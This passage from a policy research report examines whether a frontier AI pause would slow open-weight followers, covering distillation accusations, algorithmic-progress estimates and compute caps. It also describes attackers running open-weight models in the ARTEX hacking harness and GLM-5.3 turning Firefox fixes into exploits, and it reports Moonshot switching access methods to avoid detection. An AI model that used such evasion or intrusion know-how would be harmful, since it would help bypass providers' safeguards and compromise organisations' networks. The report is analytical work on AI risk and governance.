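In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude on a large scale. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with over 13 million from MiniMax, over 3.4 million from Moonshot and over 150,000 from DeepSeek. All three sought Claude's skill at reasoning, coding or using software tools, and DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning.

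Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and uses the post to argue for chip controls.

If the numbers are right, the three companies depended on Claude to very different degrees. Epoch AI assumes roughly 10,000 tokens per exchange, which would mean MiniMax got at least 100 billion tokens and DeepSeek about 1.5 billion. DeepSeek's total is less than half of what it used to distil R1 into the Qwen models. That could have helped with particular skills but is unlikely to explain DeepSeek's general progress.

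Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The quick switch suggests that MiniMax saw real value in having the newest model, and new models are the one thing a pause would take away.

None of the three companies had replied officially by 24 February, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies* (2026). The dispute grew in July, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* quotes him as saying that Moonshot had built an internal platform to switch between access methods and avoid detection.

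Moonshot gave no public answer at first, but China's Ministry of Commerce did. In CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry says the accusations lack any evidence and that American companies have distilled Chinese models too. It also points to the very short time between American and Chinese releases. *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that some industry experts likewise doubted that Fable could be the main source of K3's abilities, because Anthropic had released it so recently.

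Some evidence suggests that Moonshot trained K3 on text from Claude. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. But as Brand explains in the podcast with Lambert, a model picks up its mannerisms, including what it calls itself, early in post-training, when it learns to imitate example answers. It gains its strongest abilities later, through reinforcement learning. A model could therefore call itself Claude even if most of its skill came from elsewhere.

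### Would losing access to the leaders' models matter much?

Lambert and Brand think distillation matters less each year because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of the progress. A large reinforcement learning run can involve tens of millions of attempts at tasks, and having Fable or GPT-5.6 judge every one would be extremely expensive and probably too slow. Lambert thinks followers still use the leaders' outputs to get started in a new field, which can gain them a few months there. Both work on open models and want them to succeed, but they know from experience how developers train them.

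Lambert adds that, to his surprise, researchers who train models on worked solutions have repeatedly failed to show that the strongest model produces the best solutions for training. At the time of the podcast, the leading open set of such solutions came from QwQ-32B, an old and fairly small model. If this holds for the largest models too, a developer behind the leaders could lose access to the newest closed model with little effect on its own models.

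Followers can also distil from open-weight models instead of the leading companies' models. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough for this and may be easier to distil from. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its own model, Inkling. But distilling from open-weight models cannot teach a model to do something that no open-weight model can yet do.

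*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) agrees that training on the leading models' outputs, known as distillation, is an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but disputes that it is the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects the loss of distillation to be "a temporary setback" and to hurt independent developers most, since the big technology companies have plenty of their own data. Moonshot and Z.ai, which made some of the strongest open-weight models of 2026, are both independent. A pause might therefore slow the developers who matter most for misuse more than it slows the rest of the Chinese industry.

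### Leaders open new eras and followers close the gap

Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis divide the recent history of language models into eras of early scaling (2022–2024), reasoning (2024–2025) and, now, agents. In each era, they see the same cycle, in which a leading company found a new way to make models more useful and jumped ahead, and then other developers worked out how it was done and caught up.

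Open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones faster in each era, and Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time needed has halved each time. An updated DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview, which began the reasoning era, after 8.5 months. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5, which began the era of agents, after 4.8 months. However, GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which had scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests, so the latest halving depends on which closed model they start from.

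If the leaders stopped in the middle of an era, followers would catch up within months if this pattern held. A leader started each of the three eras, so a fourth might be long delayed. But followers can improve a lot without a new era. On the same set of tests, Kimi K2.6 scored 56.3 in April 2026 and GLM-5.2 scored 72.4 in June. An attacker could do more harm with gains like that.

The early scaling era also gives some idea of how open-weight models progress when the frontier barely advances. After GPT-4, OpenAI focused for a while on making its models cheaper and faster, and the frontier rose little until o1-preview came out in September 2024. Open-weight models kept improving. On a scale where 100 is the best result of the era, they rose from 39.9 for Llama 2 in 2023 to 86 for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. DeepSeek V3 reached 94.1 that December, just below GPT-4o at 95.5.

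This supports the view that followers keep up their speed until they reach the leaders' level. It is weak evidence of what happens afterwards, because the tests had become too easy to show whether anyone had gone much further. Meta, which made the Llama models, also had plenty of chips.

### How much can one summer show?

In August 2026, OpenAI held back part of its training while a follower, Z.ai, made a large advance. In *Path to Astra*, published that September, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August.

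Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, released in June, and attributes every gain to post-training. Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026) describes the release as a bet that Z.ai could improve coding and cybersecurity without a larger base model. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report Z.ai cites for GLM-5.3, explains the general method. Z.ai trained the original GLM-5 base on 27 trillion tokens, taught the model to handle long documents, and then applied reinforcement learning for reasoning, agents and general use, in that order. Throughout post-training, it also distilled from earlier versions of the model.

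*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai post-trained GLM-5.3 with the same recipe as GLM-5.2, but on a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces. Constellation Research quotes Z.ai as saying it modelled the new tasks on how engineers and researchers really work.

In Z.ai's own tests on the *GLM-5.3* page, the number of ExploitGym attacks completed within six hours rose from 39 to 130 in two months. Over the same period, the score on Terminal Bench 3.0, a set of difficult command-line tasks, rose from 4.6 to 28.3. The score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, rose less, from 54.7 to 62.5. Reinforcement learning works best when software can check whether an attempt succeeded, which is much easier for a cyberattack than for a laboratory experiment. Followers working alone might therefore maintain their pace better in hacking than in biology.

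GLM-5.3 shows that a follower can make a model much more dangerous without a new base model, but not that it could have done so without the leaders. Post-training can include distillation from the leaders' models, and Z.ai has not disclosed the data it used for GLM-5.3. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 was an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

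The August pause is also a poor test because of its timing. Z.ai must have done most of the work on GLM-5.3 before OpenAI's pause could affect it. OpenAI's existing models stayed on sale, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at the start of September. Because followers are months behind, any setback from an August pause would show up only in the models they released that winter. OpenAI paused training again in late September, and Moonshot still released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, but that pause also applied to only one company.

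A proper test would require all the leading companies to stop for longer than the lag between their models and open-weight ones. Researchers could then see whether open-weight models kept improving after matching the companies' last models.

### How fast would followers advance alone?

How quickly the followers could improve on the leading companies' last models depends partly on how many chips they can get, which a pause would not directly change. Epoch AI expects American export controls and slow domestic production to hold Chinese developers back for two or three years, unless they smuggle chips or rent them abroad. Lambert and Brand think smuggling and renting increased substantially in the months before July 2026. They add that Chinese developers have fewer customers to serve, which leaves more of their chips free for training.

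A simple calculation gives a rough range. Let m be the share of a follower's progress that comes from better methods and data, with the rest coming from more compute. Let d be the part of m that depends on new work by the leaders. If the compute keeps growing as before, the follower's speed as a fraction of its former pace is

s = 1 − m × d.

If m is one half and d is one fifth, the follower keeps 90% of its former speed. If both are about 0.7, it keeps about half. The lower value of d fits the view that distillation helps little and that Chinese developers can invent most of what they need, while the higher value fits the record of leading companies starting every new era.

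The loss of distillation can also be treated as a one-time setback. Suppose distillation had let a follower use a third of the compute it would otherwise need, and that more chips and better methods together triple its effective compute every six months. The follower would then lose six months once it reached the frozen frontier. That would halve its progress over the first year but reduce it by only a quarter over two years, so its average speed could recover during a long pause.

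Open-weight models would therefore probably improve at close to 100% of their former pace until they reached the frozen frontier, and at 50 to 90% of it after that. The range is a judgement, since nobody has measured m or d. Tighter chip controls could push the pace below 50%, while a breakthrough by a follower could push it above 100%.

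## How fast does algorithmic progress lower the compute a dangerous capability needs?

Each year, developers need several times less training compute to reach a given level of AI capability. Published estimates range from about 3 to about 60 times less. A cap on training compute set just below what a dangerous capability needs today might therefore fail within months. A cap set at a hundredth of what it needs could last between one and four years.

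### What the rate measures

Algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods and data, lets developers either match an existing model with less compute or build a better one with the same compute. Suppose a model took 10^25 FLOP to train in 2025, and methods become four times as efficient over the next year. In 2026, a developer could train an equally capable model with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Or the developer could use 10^25 FLOP again and get a model as good as one that would have taken 4 × 10^25 FLOP with the 2025 methods. The new model's effective compute, its training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency, would then be 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

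Epoch AI's 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what is called algorithmic progress could come from better data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain per year would make the newer model about a million times as efficient. Their designs don't differ enough to explain a gain that large. But developers now filter their training text carefully, generate artificial examples aimed at the skills they want, and spend billions of dollars on data.

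The kind of algorithmic progress most relevant to misuse is catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Researchers can measure it from release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Progress at the frontier is harder to measure because it requires knowing how well older methods would have worked with much more compute, and usually nobody has tried that.

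### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60

The most widely used estimate, that the required compute falls about threefold a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). That paper fitted a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023, a little under half of which were transformers, the design that now dominates the field. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 2024 paper's result as a halving of the required compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The 2024 paper covers only pre-training, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Its data end before reasoning models appeared, so it is now mostly of historical interest, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses a 2024 estimate of 2 to 6 times a year.

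The study also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill argues that this assumption could have made the estimated rate of progress too high or too low, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and a different method. They combined scores from 38 benchmarks into one capability number, C, for each of 179 models, and related it to training compute, F:

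C = k × ln F + b.

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within the same family of Meta's Llama models. These shared a training recipe, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. The average was k = 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

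e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The weak point is k, which rests on only 12 models from three families. A smaller k means extra compute achieves less, so better methods must account for more of the improvement. The Llama 2 models give k = 0.20 and a fourfold annual gain, while the Llama 3.1 models give k = 0.12 and a twentyfold annual gain. Including the uncertainty in each family, the annual gain ranges from a factor of 1 to a factor of 50. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the best methods for their time instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to a factor of 9.

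The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. It uses scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and, for each of 13 score levels, identifies the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. It then fits a line through those models to estimate how fast the required compute fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels was a 16-fold reduction per year. An average that gave more weight to the levels with better data was 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60.

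The individual lines vary widely. At a score of 45, the compute needed fell about 30,000-fold a year, while at a score of 50, where there were only two models, it fell twofold. One critic, in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, took this variation as a sign that the method was unreliable and blamed two models that had used unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When the author removed both, the average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16, and the critic accepted that the two models were not driving the result. The critic still thought the method overstated progress, since newer models are more likely to have trained on material close to the tests. Newer models also reason at length before answering, which improves their scores but uses more compute each time someone runs them.

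The author's overall estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls twentyfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. By the end of their discussion, the author and the critic had fairly close forecasts for the year to September 2026. The author expected the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to fall twentyfold, and the critic expected about thirteenfold. Artificial Analysis has since changed its tests, so neither forecast is easy to check.

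Epoch AI's best guess in 2026 is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 10-fold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This is a judgement that draws on all this evidence and adds no new measurement, and its author, who worked on several of the earlier estimates, says the number might change from one day to the next. One simple comparison suggests a lower rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. That improvement corresponds to a 2- to 5-fold gain a year.

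| Estimate | What it covers | Annual fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | About 3 times | 2 to 6 |
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models, without distilled ones | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI | All training, by judgement | 10 times | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 times | 2 to 200 (overall view) |
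| MIRI, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | About 60 times | 2 to 200 (overall view) |

Much of the disagreement is about whether to count distilled models. Ho and colleagues left them out because a distilled model benefits from compute that someone else spent on its teacher model. MIRI included them, arguing that anyone trying to catch up will use whatever models exist. MIRI's choice makes more sense for estimating an attacker's access to a known capability.

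*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also suggests that the rate depends on the capability level. Over the period it covers, the compute needed to reach modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000. Methods shared across the industry contributed a factor of only 7.5, while the most and least efficient developers differed by a factor of up to 61. At the frontier, most of the progress came from bigger training runs. The compute needed for existing capabilities can therefore fall very quickly even while new capabilities still require a lot of it.

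### Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5

Kimi K2.5, released less than six months after GPT-5, scored 148 on Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI) against GPT-5's 150, with roughly one-eleventh of the training compute. This saving is hard to interpret. Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and Epoch puts GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP but labels that estimate speculative.

If better methods over those months explained all of this, efficiency would be growing about 170-fold a year, far above MIRI's 60-fold. In May 2025, an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was three months older, with about eight times less compute. By the same reasoning, that would be nearly 4,000-fold a year. Both open-weight models needed roughly a tenth of the compute of the closed models they matched, despite the different time lags. Much of the saving therefore looks like a persistent difference between leaders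 and followers, so it makes little sense to convert it into an annual rate.

Distillation could explain part of that difference. If Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 partly on the outputs of stronger models, as Anthropic's accusations suggest, the 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP figure excludes the compute used to train those models. A developer without stronger models to copy might need several times more. The estimated saving also depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. Grok 4, which came out a month before GPT-5, scored 147 and took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, 86 times as much as Kimi K2.5.

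Comparing open-weight models with each other avoids some of these problems. Kimi K2.5 came out eight months after the updated DeepSeek-R1, used about 45% more compute, and scored six ECI points higher. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), earlier estimates imply that ten times the effective compute adds about 15 points. At that rate, the extra compute accounts for 2.4 of the six points, and the remaining 3.6 imply an efficiency gain of a little over twofold a year. Ho and colleagues' value of k would give a higher rate, and both scores are uncertain by several points. Still, this estimate is much closer to the bottom of the published range than the one from the GPT-5 comparison.

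### How long would a cap on training compute hold?

Algorithmic progress weakens a compute cap directly, because the cap limits the number of operations while developers learn to do more with each one. Suppose a government caps every training run at K operations, and that reaching the danger threshold would take R × K with today's methods. If efficiency grows g-fold a year, then after t years the same capability takes R × K / g^t. Developers can reach it without breaking the cap as soon as g^t = R, so the cap holds for

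t = ln R / ln g years.

The table gives the result in months.

| Efficiency gain per year (g) | Threshold needs 3 times the cap | 10 times the cap | 100 times the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 25 | 50 |
| 6 | 7 | 15 | 31 |
| 10 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 16 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 60 | 3 | 7 | 13 |

Because the delay depends on the logarithm of the cap, each tenfold reduction in the cap adds the same number of months, 25 at the slowest rate in the table and 7 at the fastest. If a model within the cap can already cross the threshold, the cap causes no delay. The uncertainty is also large. For a threshold at ten times the cap, Epoch AI's range of 2 to 50 gives a delay of 7 to 40 months.

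*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a government would have to lower the compute cap as methods improve. If methods became ten times more efficient each year, a cap of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to 10^22 within three years to offer the same protection. As the cap falls, it covers smaller clusters of chips, which are harder to find and monitor. If a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably no longer be possible.

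A server with eight H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, could perform about 2.5 × 10^23 operations in a year at full speed, which is 23 times too few to train Kimi K2.5 with the methods of January 2026. If algorithmic progress cut the compute needed tenfold each year, one such server could train an equally capable model about 16 months later. If it cut the compute threefold each year, that would take 34 months. Chips never run at full speed for a whole year, so the real dates would be somewhat later. Each training run would also take a year, and few attackers would wait that long when they can download a finished model.

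### Which rate applies to a capability that nobody has reached?

The rates of 16 and 60 are for developers catching up with an existing model, who can copy its developer's methods or train on its outputs. The first model to reach a new level has also often used more compute than necessary, so the next developer can easily use less.

None of these advantages exists for a capability that no model has yet reached. If the leading companies paused before any model crossed the danger threshold, rates of 3 to 10 times a year would be more realistic, and a cap set at a tenth of the compute the capability needs would keep it out of reach for about one to two years. If a closed model had already crossed the threshold and remained on sale, a rate of 16 or even 60 times a year would be more realistic, and the same cap would work for less than a year.

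R is also much harder to estimate for a new capability. Regulators can look up roughly how much compute GPT-5 took, but if no model can yet guide a beginner through making a pathogen, nobody knows how much compute it would take to train one. A tenfold error in R would shift the date by as much as the difference between two columns of the table.

### A cap at frontier scale would miss today's open-weight models

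The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP. A cap at that level would stop the leading companies from training anything bigger, but it would hardly affect open-weight developers. Epoch AI estimates that the strong open-weight models of late 2025 and January 2026, including DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5, were trained with between about 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Even a cap of 10^25 FLOP would have allowed all of them.

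Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, Moonshot could train a model with 17 times the compute of Kimi K2.5. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, and at that pace Moonshot would need 21 months to reach the cap. Its methods would also improve during that time, so its effective compute would grow much faster than fivefold a year. To restrict Moonshot immediately, a cap would have to be below 6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute estimated for GPT-5.

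A cap would also have to count post-training compute. Most public estimates of training compute leave it out, and MIRI's author thinks it was under 10% of pre-training compute for the vast majority of the models in the data. But GLM-5.3's large gain in hacking ability came from post-training, so a rule that covered only pre-training would have missed it.

### Would progress slow down under a cap?

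The formula assumes that methods keep improving at the same pace while the cap is in force. But researchers need compute for experiments, so a cap might slow the progress that undermines it. If it halved the rate, so that two years of progress took four, every number in the table would double.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested this idea on 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It estimated from the original papers how many operations each had taken to develop and how powerful the hardware was. The transformer, perhaps the most important of them, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips, around 100,000 times fewer operations than training Kimi K2.5. Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

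Barnett then counted how many innovations would have remained possible under different limits. About half would still have been possible even if nobody had been allowed more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or more hardware than eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically and would need support from other measures, such as legal limits.

His figures probably understate the compute the research used. Papers usually leave out failed experiments, and later teams often used far more compute to confirm that an idea still helped in large models. The list also omits innovations that closed developers keep secret. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would use it more carefully. The median compute used to develop an innovation was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028 if that continued. A cap could then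 slow research more than it would have in the past.

Counting innovations also ignores that some are more valuable than others. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which ones produced the gains. The 2024 study had implied that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from small models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for a less than tenfold gain in efficiency. Including other papers' estimates for the improvements they had not tested, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

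Gundlach and colleagues found the missing gains when they compared models of different sizes. Before transformers, most language models used a design called the LSTM. A transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a fairly low level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one, and the gap kept growing with compute. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimate that the switch to early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data, worked out in 2022, reduced it by a further factor of 3.7. These two changes account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

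If this is right, much of what looks like steady invention came from using a few good ideas at ever larger scale. Limits on compute could then slow algorithmic progress substantially, as the researchers point out. Small developers would also have gained much less from algorithmic progress than large ones. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the period might be only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in chips over a decade.

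There is little evidence for this at the scales that matter. The largest models in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, and the results for 2023 depend on extrapolating across several orders of magnitude. The experiments also did not cover better data or reinforcement learning, which have driven much of the progress since. Epoch AI observes that capabilities kept improving over the past year although training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

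The two studies are compatible. A researcher with a few chips could have invented the transformer under almost any cap, but its full value appeared only in large training runs. Which effect matters more depends on the level of the cap. A cap at frontier scale would let open-weight developers keep scaling up and get the gains that come with size. A cap below the size of their current runs would cut off those gains, and progress would then depend on data, post-training and ideas that work at a fixed scale. It would probably slow, but neither study suggests it would stop.

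### Efficiency helps leaders and followers at the same time

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe what cheaper training does to competition. They combine better methods with cheaper chips, since a developer's budget is in dollars. With an investment of i dollars, a developer reaches performance

p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where f_h turns dollars into operations and f_a turns operations into performance. Both functions improve over time.

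Algorithmic progress has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model each year. The companies with the largest budgets benefit from this too, so they can stay ahead even as their old capabilities spread.

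A pause by the leading companies would suspend the performance effect for them, while the access effect would continue for everyone else. Pilz and colleagues discuss a similar case, where performance has a natural ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so the leaders had little room to improve and others caught up. A pause would create such a ceiling by agreement, and how quickly the leaders lost their advantage would then depend mainly on the rates of catch-up progress.

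Cheaper chips add to the access effect. According to Pilz and colleagues, the computing power that a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years, or grown 1.4-fold a year. If methods also improve threefold a year, the two trends together cut the cost of training a model to a fixed level by a little over fourfold a year. Cheaper chips don't change the number of operations a training run needs, so a cap on operations doesn't account for them, but they let more people afford a run just below the cap.

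### What does it cost to run a model?

Someone who downloads an open-weight model pays only to run it, and that cost has also fallen quickly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites estimates that the price of a fixed capability falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task and the level. These figures overstate progress in methods because prices also reflect cheaper hardware and business decisions. A MIRI author cites a study that counted all the text models produce while working on a task, which matters because newer models tend to write more. The study estimated that the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, with better methods accounting for a factor of about 3.

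For many attacks, the cost of running a model is already too small to matter. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* mentions a study in which language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Harder attacks cost more. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Most criminal groups can still afford that, so whether a model can produce a working attack at all usually matters more than what it costs to run.

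Reasoning models can also make up for some training by working longer on each problem. Epoch AI cites an estimate that, on some tests, this gave early reasoning models the same gain as about ten times the pre-training compute. A cap on training would not limit how long a model runs on each problem. Longer runs can be expensive, though. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B took about a tenth of the training compute of the older Qwen2.5-72B and beat it on tests, but it cost more to use because it wrote much more before answering.

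Developers can also trade in the other direction, using more compute in training so that the model needs less to run. They do this by training a small model on far more text than its size would normally justify. One estimate is that cutting the compute needed to run a model tenfold takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. Epoch AI found that training data per active parameter in open-weight models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that recent models used 20 times the amount recommended in 2022 research. A strict compute cap would make this harder, because developers would have to choose between a more capable model and a smaller one.

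Once a dangerous capability fits on a home computer, attackers can use it without renting hardware. Until then, most attackers without their own servers have to rent chips, which gives the rental company at least some chance of noticing. In August 2025, Somala and Emberson of Epoch AI found that models that fit on a consumer graphics chip matched the frontier within a year. If that still holds, these models are at most about eight months behind the best open-weight models. The finding is older than most of the hacking results of 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated it for long tasks such as breaking into a network, where small models may do worse.

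## Which dangerous capabilities can already be downloaded?

People can already download models capable of running familiar kinds of computer intrusion against many targets at once, or of turning some published security fixes into working attacks. The hardest hacking still requires a closed model. In biology, Anthropic judges that its closed models have reached the first of its two danger thresholds, and it is unclear how close open-weight models are.

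A pause cannot delay a capability that open-weight models already have, so what it could still prevent depends on how capable a model must be before each kind of misuse becomes dangerous.

### Running familiar attacks against many targets

The American security company CrowdStrike reported the clearest case of attackers using an open-weight developer's model. On 29 October 2026, it said that Vapor Panda, a hacking group it links to China, had targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) lists foreign ministries, telecom providers, and American defence and semiconductor companies among the targets.

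Vapor Panda used ARTEX, a free Chinese program for penetration testing, which means attacking a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. ARTEX contains no AI model. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* describes it as a harness, software that connects a model of the user's choice to hacking tools and divides an intrusion into tasks for several agents. Vapor Panda ran it mostly on a DeepSeek model, and also on a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. A human operator stayed in charge and gave the agents instructions in Chinese when they reached a decision point.

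The group mainly gained speed. In The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike says that a person hacking by hand typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes the company as saying that such tools let "small teams" quickly scale up intrusions across many targets. The techniques were mostly old. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* reports that Meyers told Korean reporters organisations can still detect these attacks if they watch their networks around the clock.

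It is less clear how many of the attacks succeeded. CrowdStrike confirmed in its report that the group was active inside nine organisations. The company separately told a news site that about 140 had been compromised, but it has only moderate confidence in some of those cases. The true number is therefore at least nine and probably much higher.

A case from South Korea is better evidence of what a model can do for a weaker attacker, because Vapor Panda was already capable before it had AI. In September and early October, someone stole customer data from several South Korean financial firms, affecting about 67,000 people. CrowdStrike's *Counter Adversary Operations* page describes the attacker as unknown, and iTnews reports that the company suspects a single person in China. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* reports that the attacker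 ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and used GLM-5.3, Grok 4.6 and Claude for other work.

The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* quotes the FBI as saying that the tool lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. Chinese models were the most common on the ARTEX installations the FBI analysed, and most attackers chose DeepSeek's Flash models because they are cheap, fairly capable and have weak safeguards.

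CrowdStrike saw about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in only part of October. Some of the increase may come from investigators learning what to look for, but the change since the previous year is hard to dispute. In July 2025, the security company Forescout published a test of 50 models on finding and exploiting software flaws. All 16 open-source models did badly, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMs Fall Short in Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation*. Forescout considered them unsuitable even for basic research into flaws.

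DeepSeek's Flash models are much weaker than the best models anyone can download. If they are already good enough for this kind of attack, a pause at the frontier comes too late to prevent it.

### Did the attackers need downloadable weights?

None of these cases shows that attackers ran a model on their own machines. DeepSeek publishes its weights but also sells access to its models, and an attacker can use either. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Vapor Panda may have cut its costs by running models itself, since the agents that planned one intrusion read about 1.4 billion tokens. This is a supposition, and the savings might have been small. In Hacktron's *php2shell*, a security company's test of several models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash read 26.4 million tokens and cost $4.15 in total. At that rate, 1.4 billion tokens would cost about $220.

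Some attackers do use online services. Amazon found ARTEX users who stole other people's access keys for AI models and used them to pay for the AI that searched for more keys. According to its documentation, ARTEX also appears to work with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of these attacks could probably have gone ahead even if DeepSeek had kept its weights private, provided it sold access just as freely.

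The cases therefore show that models at the open-weight level are capable enough for such attacks, but not that publishing the weights made the attacks possible. The capability matters more for judging a frontier pause, because a pause would leave both the weights and DeepSeek's service available.

### Turning security fixes into attacks

Epoch AI's study of 29 October found that GLM-5.3, a downloadable model, could turn security fixes for Mozilla's Firefox browser into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla publishes the corrected code before the update reaches users, so anyone who can work out the flaw from the fix has a short time to attack browsers that still contain it.

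In one case, the researchers used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. But Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that such an attack has several stages. A criminal would still have to lure people to the page and use the files it collected.

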